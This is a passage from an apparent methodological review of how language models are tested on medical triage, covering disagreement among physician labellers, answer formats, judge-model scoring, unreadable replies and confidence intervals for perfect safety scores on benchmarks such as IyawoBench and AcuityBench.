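A single author assigned IyawoBench's labels, so readers cannot tell how many of its 100 critical cases other doctors would dispute. Some of its findings could hold even if many cases were relabelled. Llama 3.1 8B downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies. If other doctors judged that 20 of those 77 patients could safely go to hospital later that day, the model would still have downgraded 57 of the remaining 80 emergencies. The other two models' perfect strict scores are harder to interpret, because the emergencies may have been easy to recognise.

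AcuityBench used five raters per case, drawn from a panel of 20 emergency physicians. Linzmayer and colleagues gave them Reddit posts, chatbot conversations, messages to doctors and vignettes. Physicians could choose two neighbouring levels if they thought both were reasonable.

To measure disagreement on a case, the researchers counted how many levels apart each pair of physicians was, squared that number and took the average across all pairs. A physician who had chosen two levels counted as agreeing with either. Cases with an average above 0.75 went into an "ambiguous" set. The examples below are invented.

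| Five physicians' votes | Average squared gap | How the case is treated |
|---|---|---|
| D, D, D, D, D | 0 | Clear, correct answer D |
| D, D, D, C, C | 0.6 | Clear, correct answer D |
| D, D, D, D, B | 1.6 | Ambiguous |

The panel rated 667 cases, of which 217, almost a third, were ambiguous. A split between neighbouring levels cannot raise the average above 0.75, so in each ambiguous case at least two physicians were two or more levels apart. For example, one might choose the emergency department now and another an appointment within weeks. Agreement on these cases was barely better than chance, at 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

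Under this rule, if a model answers C for the patient in the second row of the table, its answer counts as a dangerous downgrade in its safety score, even though two of the five physicians also chose C.

Real messages were harder to label than invented ones. The panel was split on 133 of the 362 Reddit posts (37%), compared with 18 of the 60 synthetic messages to doctors (30%). Tidy vignettes and shared guidelines probably contributed to the near-perfect agreement among the three raters in the ChatGPT Health study.

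The panel did not check the 247 labels that the researchers reused from earlier datasets. These labels cover all 78 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study and nearly two-thirds of the 262 cases whose agreed answer is D, so the panel did not check most of the benchmark's critical cases.

Emergency physicians may also have a different threshold for choosing D than family doctors. Their instructions were to choose D if a patient needed care urgently or needed an emergency department's equipment, such as scanners or monitors.

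### When two answers are correct

A boundary label such as C/D counts either of two neighbouring levels as correct. In the ChatGPT Health study, 12 of the original 30 scenarios had this label, including appendicitis, bleeding from the stomach or upper gut, and a blood clot in the leg. For the clot, the supplement cites British guidance that the patient needs a scan within 24 hours. Someone who can get one at a clinic the next morning can wait, while someone who falls ill on a Saturday night may have to go to the emergency department. A chatbot can't distinguish these patients without information about which clinics are open, so the label allows both answers.

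In these scenarios, a drop from D to C never counts as an error, so ChatGPT Health scored 99.5% by giving C or D in 382 of 384 responses. The supplementary tables combine the two answers, so if only D had been correct, under-triage across the 14 scenarios labelled D or C/D could have been from 8%, if nearly all those answers were D, to 93%, if they were all C.

The invented model from the 100-case example shows the effect on a strict score. It kept 16 of its 20 critical cases at "refer now", moved three to "refer today" and gave "treat here" to one. Suppose that a panel decides that "refer today" is also acceptable for four of the 20 cases: the three that the model moved down one level and one that it kept at the top. There are three ways to report the result:

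- Ignoring the panel's decision leaves the strict score at 16 / 20 = 80%.
- Accepting either answer for the four cases raises it to 19 / 20 = 95%.
- Removing the four cases from the critical set gives 15 / 16, or about 94%.

Very different models can also get the same score on boundary cases. In AcuityBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all tested in April 2026, each scored 100% on the 91 cases labelled C/D. The first two usually chose D. Llama tended to answer C whatever the case, so it got most of the A/B cases wrong.

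In their respiratory study, Xiao and colleagues reported results with and without acceptable alternatives. Allowing the alternatives raised ChatGPT-5.5's agreement with the labels from 77.3% to 88.7%, and Grok 4.1's from 63.3% to 75.3%. The ranking of the three models did not change.

### Cases that resemble real use

Doctors usually write vignettes with a diagnosis in mind, and they describe symptoms differently from patients. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, tested whether this affects results. They drew 45 posts at random from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, using quotas to match the mix of complaints that people enter into symptom checkers. Two physicians labelled the posts. In November 2023, the researchers gave these posts and Semigran's 45 vignettes to five language models,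 including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

| Average of five models | Real posts | Semigran's vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at least as urgent as the label | 95.6% | 87.1% |
| Emergencies recognised | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The models gave safer advice overall on the real posts, yet recognised fewer of the emergencies, though chance could explain the second difference. The ranking changed too, with Llama 2 moving from last place on the vignettes to second on the posts. (The paper defines its safety measure as the share of emergencies identified, but its figures fit only the broader meaning in the table.)

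All five models are long out of date, but any representative test will, like this study, contain few emergencies. The spread of the study's published results implies that only two of its 45 posts were emergencies. At that rate, evaluators would need about 2,250 posts to collect 100 critical cases. A representative sample is therefore good for estimating how often a model's advice is right in everyday use, but evaluators who want to measure dangerous downgrades have to seek out emergencies.

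### Assembling a critical set

These steps would avoid most of the problems above:

1. Decide who will use the model and where, then list the emergencies that matter in that setting. A clinic in Oyo State needs severe malaria and meningitis, while a consumer chatbot needs stroke and asthma.
2. Include both an obvious and an evolving presentation of each illness where possible, and report the two groups separately. Add new illnesses before adding more versions of the same patient.
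3. Base the wording on real messages from people in that setting. Keep some cases unpublished, since models may have seen published ones in training.
4. Ask several clinicians to label each case independently, before any discussion. They should not have written the case, and some should work in the setting where people will use the model. They should see exactly the facts that the model will see.
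5. Before running the model, write down the least urgent acceptable level for each case and what it assumes about access to care, such as a clinic that can do a scan the next day.
6. Publish every clinician's vote. Report the strict score for cases where all of them chose the most urgent level, and separately for cases where only a majority did.
7. If cases are added later, run the old ones again at the same time, because the company may have changed the model.

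## Getting an answer from the model and scoring it

Evaluators have to turn each reply into a level on the scale. They can make the model choose a level, or they can let it answer in prose and then decide which level its advice matches. The method can affect how many dangerous downgrades they find. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues found in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) that six models under-triaged 21% of emergencies when they had to answer the patient's message with a single letter, and 50% when they could answer the same message freely. An earlier experiment by the same group had suggested the opposite.

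### Forced choice and free text

A forced-choice prompt lists the triage levels and instructs the model to choose one. The prompt in the ChatGPT Health study instructed the model to give a short explanation, a letter from A to D and a confidence score, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. A program can read the letter, so scoring takes little work and leaves little room for argument about what the model chose.

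But people who consult a chatbot read its advice, which may not match the letter. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) asked each chatbot for a triage level, its reasons and the next steps. One case was a confused elderly man with hypothermia and a head injury who had been wandering on a main road at night. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B both chose the level for care within 24 to 48 hours but recommended immediate hospital care in the same reply. They counted both replies as missed emergencies, though anyone who followed the written advice would have taken him to hospital.

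Small changes to a forced-choice prompt can also have large effects. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on the ChatGPT Health vignettes, then repeated the test with a prompt that limited the explanation to two or three sentences. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.4%, while DeepSeek-R1 7B's fell from 50.0% to 29.5%, probably because it relies on long reasoning before it answers.

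With free text, the model replies as it would to a user, and a coder assigns a triage level to the reply. The coder may be a person or a second language model (a judge model). This is closer to real use, but the coder can assign the wrong level. The coder also needs a rule for replies that give more than one piece of advice.

### An asthma attack that models missed only by letter

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether the exam-like prompt was the reason ChatGPT Health had missed some emergencies. They ran five models on 17 scenarios. For an asthma attack, they kept the patient's details the same and changed only the answer format, running each model 25 times in each format.

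| Trials in which the model advised emergency care | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

On this one case, GPT-5.2 would score 16% or 100% on strict safety, depending on the format. The prompt's other restrictions mattered much less. In a smaller test using the asthma case and a diabetic ketoacidosis case, GPT-5.2 was right in 5 of 10 trials whether or not the researchers banned clarifying questions, capped the answer at 150 words or told it to use only the information in the message. In free text, it was right in all 10.

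Forcing the models to answer with a letter caused errors only with some versions of the patient's message. When the researchers cut the message to the minimum, all five models chose the emergency letter every time. With a longer message in a patient's voice, the models chose it in 12 of 25 trials. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a perfect record in the table, chose it in none of its five trials.

The experiment had other limits. ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they tested other models. Language models wrote the scenarios, although a physician specified the cases and reviewed every prompt. Two of the five tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also coded the free-text replies. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy was only 6.4 percentage points higher in free text, and that comparison changed both the instructions and the answer format.

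The pattern did not hold for the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health study. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for the emergency option in all 16 versions of the case when given the original prompt with symptoms only. When the researchers removed the answer format, both judge models rated its advice one level below emergency.

### Twelve models that were less urgent in conversation

In AcuityBench, Linzmayer and colleagues gave 12 models the same 527 cases in both formats, each with a single agreed level. They ran each case five times per format and kept the most common answer. A judge model, GPT-4.1, coded the conversational replies. Under-triage was higher and over-triage lower in the conversational format for every model. The table shows five of the models, including those with the largest and smallest rises in under-triage.

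| | Under-triage, letter | Under-triage, conversation | Over-triage, letter | Over-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.0% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 35.7% | 31.3% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.7% | 30.2% | 13.9% | 4.7% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy was 77.2% in both formats, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the doubling of its under-triage rate. These rates cover all four levels of urgency, not just emergencies. When the models' results were pooled, conversation improved accuracy on the two least urgent levels and reduced it on the two most urgent.

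When the two formats disagreed, the conversational reply was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, the models often began with a less urgent suggestion, such as calling a doctor or going to urgent care, and only later listed the signs that mean a patient should go to an emergency department. Linzmayer and colleagues told the judge to code the main recommendation, so a reply like this would usually count as level C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

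Besides using a different format, the letter prompt defined D as a case that needs an emergency department's resources and C as one that an outpatient clinic can handle. The conversational prompt gave no definitions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the definitions rather than the format.

### The same patients in four formats

In October 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an experiment that used the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. They gave six models each vignette in its original wording and rewritten as a message a patient might write, with the same facts. Each model answered each version twice with a forced choice of letter and twice in free text, except that it answered the original wording in free text only once. A physician who had not seen any model's answers checked the rewritten messages, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or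 the urgency.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Free text at least doubled under-triage of the emergencies with either wording, but overall accuracy changed by a few points at most. The researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation restores triage performance. They also changed the paper's title, which originally attributed the problem to the evaluation format, "not model capability".

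Every under-triaged free-text reply was coded C. For the ketoacidosis patient with symptoms only, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The judges often coded these replies as C because they were told to ignore contingency advice and the consumer scale has no same-day level. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D in all 12 trials.

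The experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't show whether the models' advice changed between formats or only the scoring did, because each format produced a new answer. They acknowledge this, but elsewhere in the paper they argue that the advice was the same and only the scoring changed. The models may have given less urgent advice in prose. Separating the two explanations would require scoring one set of free-text replies under several rules.

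A single-message test also ends the conversation after the model's first reply. About 60% of the free-text replies made emergency care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. In real use, the patient could answer, and the advice might change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance, so that testers can answer the model's questions before scoring its advice.

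### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because of the cases used. The result most favourable to free text came from one asthma scenario written by a language model. On the original asthma vignette with symptoms only, the six models in the October experiment mostly fell short of D in every format. They chose D in 4 of 12 trials with the original prompt, 2 of 12 when answering with a single letter and none of 12 in free text.

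The effect of the format also depends on the model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* used the 60 vignettes, rewritten as patients' messages, to test three small open models. Free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 16.7 points and lowered that of Gemma 3 12B by 10. Whichever format the prompt used, a simple classifier could identify the emergencies almost perfectly from a model's internal activity while the model was reading the case. This information was harder to recover just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format affects the model mainly when it produces its answer, although the study did not rule out differences in how it reads the case.

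The coding rule can matter just as much. The two replies below are invented.

| Reply and patient | Main recommendation | Most urgent action mentioned | First action for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See a doctor today. Go to the emergency department if you can't finish a sentence." The patient can speak normally. | C | D | C |
| "See a doctor today. Check your ketones now, and go to the emergency department if you can't." The patient has no meter. | C | D | D |

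Coding the most urgent action gives the first reply credit for a warning that doesn't apply to the patient. Coding the main recommendation misses an instruction in the second reply that does apply. Only the third rule distinguishes between the two patients, and it requires the vignette to include the relevant fact.

Weilnhammer and colleagues scored each free-text answer by the most urgent action it recommended, and found that free text did not increase under-triage. When they asked the chatbots for one sentence of advice without showing them a triage scale, 96.2% of emergencies got emergency advice, compared with about 94% when the chatbots had to choose a level. This scoring rule does not fully explain the result, because a single sentence leaves little room for a soft opening followed by a warning. The cases were also psychiatric, so the chatbots had fewer measurements to tell the patient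 to check.

Free text will probably produce more under-triage than a forced letter if coders go by the main recommendation. AcuityBench is the best evidence for this, since all 12 of its models moved in that direction over hundreds of cases. The March asthma result is an exception, and it shows that a forced letter can hide good advice as well as bad.

### How far to trust a judge model

Judge models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Two AcuityBench researchers independently coded 132 replies using the judge's rules. The judge agreed with one of them on 74.8% of replies and with the other on 83.8%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 73.3%. Each figure excludes replies that either member of the pair found unclear. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with the human coders on 81.6% of replies, and the coders agreed with each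 other on 82.6%.

AcuityBench's judge also showed no consistent tendency to choose less urgent levels than the two researchers. It chose the less urgent level in 12 of its 33 disagreements with one researcher and 10 of its 19 with the other. A biased judge is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in under-triage. But the researchers applied the same rule as the judge, so their agreement with it is no evidence that a patient would understand the replies the same way. One researcher found no clear level of urgency in 15 of the 132 replies, and the other in only one. The judge had to pick a level for every reply because it had no "unclear" option.

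Two judges can also agree on most replies but differ widely on the few that determine a safety score. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' October experiment, two judge models disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text replies to patients' messages. The six models also gave 24 free-text replies to the four emergency vignettes in their original wording. One judge coded 11 of these as under-triage (46%) and the other coded 6 (25%). Most of the difference came from the ketoacidosis vignette that gave only symptoms, where one judge coded one of the six replies as advising emergency care and the other coded five.

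A physician then reviewed a small sample that included many difficult replies. For the 15 most contested replies, the physician's reading of the model's recommendation always matched that of at least one judge. However, the triage level the physician considered appropriate was within the study's accepted range in only six of the 15. The physician was disagreeing with the reference labels in the other cases, so better judges would not fix the problem.

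Some judges have had much less checking. Marimuthu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether each model's explanation supported the letter it chose, and it found support in only 35% to 53% of replies. They give two examples of fabricated details it caught as evidence that the judge is reliable. In one, a model suggested that a new father might have postpartum depression, which the paper calls biologically impossible. Fathers can become depressed after a birth, so the example is a reason to doubt the judge.

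### Replies with no readable level

A non-answer is a reply with no readable disposition. In the first version of IyawoBench, Gabriel and colleagues used a program that searched each reply for "REFER_NOW", "REFER_TODAY" or "TREAT_HERE" and took the first one it found. If it found none, it recorded a non-answer. Qwen 3 32B got 2 of the 200 cases right (1.0%) and GPT OSS 20B got 1 (0.5%), mostly because the program couldn't read their replies. Both still scored 100% for safety because a non-answer didn't count as "TREAT_HERE".

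The same non-answer therefore counted as wrong in the accuracy score and as safe in the safety score. The next table shows the lenient score recalculated under three other rules. The paper doesn't give the number of readable replies to critical cases, so the table assumes that only the correct replies were readable and that all of them were for critical cases.

| Treatment of non-answers | Qwen 3 32B | GPT OSS 20B |
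|---|---|---|
| Safe, as published | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Failure | 2 of 100 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Excluded | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Separate category | 2 safe, 0 unsafe, 98 unreadable | 1 safe, 0 unsafe, 99 unreadable |

Exclusion keeps the perfect score, but the score is then based on very few replies. If those correct replies were all for less urgent cases, there would be no critical cases left to score. The separate category is the most informative option because it shows that the test provides almost no evidence about how these two models handle emergencies.

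Counting non-answers as failures is fair if the clinic's software needs one of the three phrases, since the health worker would get no recommendation. But it may understate the models' medical judgement. Gabriel and colleagues read 20 of the non-answers from each model and found sensible reasoning and appropriate advice in ordinary language. They had also limited replies to 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Both models tend to reason at length before answering, so the limit may have cut some replies off before the model gave its decision.

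For any test, suppose that there are n critical cases, of which the model keeps k at the most urgent level and gives no readable answer for m. The strict score is then:

- k / n if non-answers count as failures
- k / (n − m) if the evaluators exclude them
- (k + m) / n if every missing answer would have been correct

Weilnhammer and colleagues were initially missing labels for 26 of 1,680 trials. In nine of these, the program had missed a level that the chatbot gave. The researchers repeated the other 17 trials and recovered 11 labels. The remaining six trials used Grok-3 and Grok-4, which were no longer available through the researchers' service, and five of the six were emergencies. Counting those five as errors raised emergency under-triage from 23 of 415 (5.5%) to 28 of 420 (6.7%).

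That change is small because the figure pools 15 chatbots. Grok-3 was given 28 emergencies and answered 23 correctly, but three answers are missing. Its strict score is 82.1% if the missing answers count as failures, 92.0% if they are excluded and 92.9% if all three would have been correct. The missing answers were timeouts, with no sign of a refusal, so 82.1% is probably too low. If a model had refused to discuss suicide, the missing answers would be part of its behaviour, and excluding them would hide a failure.

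Parsing faults can also produce wrong triage levels instead of missing ones. In a side experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues' program at first could not handle formatting marks, such as those for bold type, and recorded false over-triage for the models that used them. IyawoBench's program took the first matching phrase it found, so it would score a reply that began "TREAT_HERE would be unsafe, so REFER_NOW" as TREAT_HERE.

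### A scoring procedure

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by settling the rules before they collect any answers:

1. Test the format that people will use. If clinic software displays a level, use its exact prompt and read that level. If patients will read prose, score the prose. Run the critical cases in the other format too, and report both results.
2. Write a rule for mixed advice. Code the first action that this patient would take to get care, given the facts in the vignette. Ignore a warning about symptoms the patient doesn't have, and count an instruction whose condition the patient already meets.
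3. If the vignette doesn't settle the condition, mark the reply as conditional and report the score with such replies counted each way.
4. Record the place and the time of care separately before converting them to a level, so that "see a doctor today" does not disappear into a two-day category.
5. Have two clinicians code every free-text reply to a critical case without knowing which model wrote it. A judge model can code the rest if it has an "unclear" option and people check a sample. Report agreement on the critical cases separately.
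6. Save the full text of every reply. Read any that the program can't parse, and repeat trials that failed for technical reasons.
7. Report the remaining non-answers at each correct level, with the reason for each. Give the strict score with non-answers counted as failures, and again without them.

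## Confidence intervals when few or no failures are seen

In the first IyawoBench test, all six models scored 100 out of 100 on the lenient measure. But a model that fails one critical case in every 200 would get a perfect score on a 100-case test about 61% of the time, since 0.995^100 is 0.61. So when evaluators see no failures, they need to report how high the failure rate could still be.

Doctors faced this problem long before language models. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, in their first series of keyhole operations. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without heart monitors. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently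 low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero.

### What a 95% interval claims

Suppose evaluators repeatedly drew 100 new critical cases from the same source, tested the same model on them and calculated an interval each time. With a sound 95% method, at least about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true safety rate, meaning its score on an unlimited supply of such cases. The share of intervals that contain the true rate is called the method's coverage.

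The 95% in a confidence interval describes how the method performs over many repetitions, not the chance that the true rate lies in the one interval a study prints. A Bayesian credible interval does give that chance. It starts from an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test (a prior) and updates it with the results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often confuse the two.

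The calculations below also assume that the answers are independent, which is false when several answers share a case or scenario. The interval describes only how a model would do on more cases from the same source, which for IyawoBench means more vignettes from the same program.

### 100 safe answers out of 100

The textbook method, called the Wald interval, takes the observed score and adds and subtracts a margin of

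1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

where n is the number of critical cases. With a score of 100%, the term 1 − score is zero, the margin disappears and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% gets a perfect score on 37% of 100-case tests, and each time the Wald interval would wrongly exclude the true rate. Its coverage for that model is therefore at most 63%.

Adding cases doesn't reliably fix this. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that, for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 cases, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The extra case moves the upper limit after one observed failure just below 0.5%, so every test with exactly one failure now gives an interval that misses the true rate.

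The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by calculating the margin from each possible true rate instead of the observed score. It keeps every true rate s that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the result. For a perfect score, the lowest such rate satisfies

1 − s = z × √(s × (1 − s) / n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides and cancelling 1 − s gives s = n / (n + z²). For 100 cases, that is 100 / 103.84, or 96.3%.

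The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the probability of the result directly. A model with a true safety rate s answers all n cases safely with probability s^n. The lower limit is the rate at which this probability is 2.5%, so s = 0.025^(1/n), or 96.4% for 100 cases.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It uses a prior that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and takes the middle 95% of the updated distribution. For a score of 100 out of 100, the lower limit is about 97.5%, and Brown and colleagues set the upper limit to 100%. They also found that the interval's coverage drops sharply when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. Their modified version uses the exact interval's lower limit for a perfect score, which is 96.4% in this example.

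A 95% interval normally allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. When a model gets every case right, no higher score is possible, and evaluators of safety only need to know how low the true rate could be. They can therefore put the whole 5% at the lower end, which gives a one-sided limit of 0.05^(1/n) for n cases, or 97.0% when n = 100.

This one-sided limit is the source of the "rule of three". The limit is the failure rate f at which (1 − f)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.00, and for small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f. So f is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 cases. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples of more than 30. For the two-sided exact interval, the upper limit is about 3.7/n.

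| Method | Lower limit for a perfect score | 100 out of 100 | Failures allowed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Always 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Wilson | n / (n + 3.84) | 96.3% | 37 |
| Exact, two-sided | 0.025^(1/n) | 96.4% | 36 |
| Jeffreys, unmodified | Needs software | 97.5% | 25 |
| Exact, one-sided | 0.05^(1/n) | 97.0% | 30 |

### Which method to use

Statisticians disagree mainly about the exact interval. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes it as the "gold standard", but notes that its coverage is above the stated level for almost all true rates. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists that coverage never fall below 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) shows that, because of this caution, the exact interval needs a larger sample than the Wilson or Jeffreys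 interval to reach the same width.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval because it is the simplest to present. It adds about two successes and two failures to the data, then applies the Wald formula. It is a poor choice for perfect scores because it extends past 100%. For 100 out of 100, it runs from 95.6% to 100.7%.

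Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods for language-model evaluations by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (Wald intervals, for a score like this) contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on average, but much less often when it was near 100%, where safety scores lie. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start, both had coverage close to 95%. For a score of 100 out of 100, the Bayesian interval has a lower limit of 96.4%.

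The bootstrap did badly too. It draws many new samples from the observed answers, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies between them. If the observed answers include no failures, the new samples won't either, so the score won't vary.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested language models on 300 questions that patients had posted online, of which 26 were emergencies. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, never rated an emergency two or more levels too low. The paper gives the bootstrap interval for that failure rate as 0.000 to 0.000, but the exact interval runs from 0% to 13.2%. Zhou and Li warn that a zero in so small a sample does not guarantee safety, but a reader who looks only at the table would think the rate was certain to be zero. The same four models recognised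 only 11 to 17 of the 26 emergencies and rated the rest one level too low.

The Wilson interval is a good default for a table that mixes perfect and imperfect scores. There is a stronger case for the exact one-sided limit when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because its coverage cannot fall below the stated level when the answers are independent. If the limit is too cautious, the only drawback is needing some extra test cases.

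### A printed interval that doesn't match its method

In the first version of IyawoBench, Gabriel and colleagues state that they calculated their intervals with the Wilson method. However, the interval they report for all six safety scores, 96.4% to 100%, matches the exact method. The Wilson method gives a lower bound of 96.3%.

The accuracy intervals for the two models with mostly unreadable replies have the same mismatch. For Qwen 3 32B, which got 2 of 200 answers correct, the paper reports 0.1% to 3.6%, which is again the exact interval. The Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%. The accuracy intervals for the other four models are within 0.1 percentage points of Wilson intervals, so the table probably mixes methods.

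A difference of 0.1 points on the safety score is about one patient in 1,000 and doesn't change any conclusion, but it could easily have been larger. If the software had used an unmodified Jeffreys interval under the same label, the printed lower limit would have been 97.5%, and the highest failure rate in the interval would have looked about a third lower. Readers can check the interval for a perfect score with a calculator if the study states the method and the number of cases.

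### From a percentage to patients

A lower limit of 96.4% means that the test result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.6%. In every 1,000 critical cases like those in the test, the model could tell as many as 36 patients to stay at the clinic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose strict scores were also perfect, the limit of 36 per 1,000 applies to all downgrades, including those to "refer today".

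The 36 is a cautious upper limit, and it would be wrong to use it as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations. For example, a health ministry that compared a model's upper limit with its nurses' average would be unfair to the model.

Multiplying several upper limits makes the problem worse. If a model and the doctor who checks it each have an upper limit of 3%, the product is 0.09%, but it no longer has the 5% chance of error that each limit had. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this point about the rule of three, and adds that mixing the rule with ordinary estimates can lead to incoherent comparisons.

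Forecasting failures requires an average failure rate, which depends heavily on the prior when no failures have been seen. With 100 safe answers out of 100, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 1/102, or about 10 per 1,000. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/101, or about 5 per 1,000. Both priors are meant to be neutral, but the first forecast is about twice the second. Evidence from earlier models or similar cases could help narrow the range of forecasts, but evaluators would have to explain why it applies to the new model.

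### How many cases it takes

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose that evaluators want to show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below f. If they see no failures, they need enough cases that a model with a failure rate of f would have had at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For a 1% limit, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 cases. For 0.1%, it is 2,995.

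One failure changes the requirement a good deal. The evaluators then need a sample in which a model with a failure rate of f would have had at most a 5% chance of zero or one failure:

(1 − f)^n + n × f × (1 − f)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

For a 1% limit, the smallest n is 473. The table gives the number of critical cases for three limits.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
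|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

IyawoBench has only 100 critical cases, so it can show that a model's failure rate is below 5% but not that it is below 1%, even if the model fails none of them.

Estimating a failure rate takes far more cases than showing that it is below a limit. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue that the margin of error should be a fraction of the rate itself, between 10% and 50%. A margin of four percentage points is reasonable for a rate of 10% but useless for one of 0.1%. They calculate that estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 2,500 cases with the Wilson method and 3,300 with the exact method.

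### Fixing the tolerable rate before testing

Evaluators should decide how many missed emergencies the service could accept before they see the results, because a limit chosen afterward will tend to be one that the model meets. For example, a network of clinics that expects 2,000 critical patients a year might decide that it could accept at most 20 missed emergencies, or 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit, the network would need to test it on 299 critical cases with no failures, or 473 with at most one.

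Some published thresholds are looser, such as the 95% lenient score in one of Gabriel and Olawuyi's failure labels and the 5% threshold for under-triage in the August 2026 validation study. On 100 critical cases, a model with one failure would meet a 5% threshold because its one-sided upper confidence limit is 4.7%. With two failures, the upper limit would be 6.2%, which is too high to meet the threshold.

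A test plan that allows no failures can reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, would fail at least one of 299 cases, and so be rejected, about 26% of the time. Testing 473 cases and allowing one failure would lower that chance to 8%, but it requires 174 more cases.

Evaluators also have to choose between these plans in advance. If they test 299 cases, see one failure, and then add 174 cases so that the model can still pass under the second plan, they give the model two chances to pass. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 1% passes at the first stage 5.0% of the time and after the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the total risk of wrongly accepting it is 7.6% instead of 5%. The same problem arises if they change the prompt after a failure and report only the final run on the same cases.

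### A 7.7% miss rate from 13 patients

Readers can easily overlook a small denominator when a study leads with a much larger number. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026) used Claude Sonnet to triage 368 synthetic patients at a simulated Indian hospital. They report a critical miss rate of 7.7% and call it comparable to the 10% to 15% disagreement between people who triage by hand.

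Only 13 of the 368 patients were critical, and the model recognised 12 of them, so the 7.7% miss rate reflects a single patient. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 36.0%, which is compatible with missing one emergency in 500 or more than a third of them. This range is too wide to compare the model with human triage. Gupta and colleagues report Wilson intervals for their overall agreement figures, which have denominators of 120 to 368, but not for the miss rate, where the small sample makes an interval most important.

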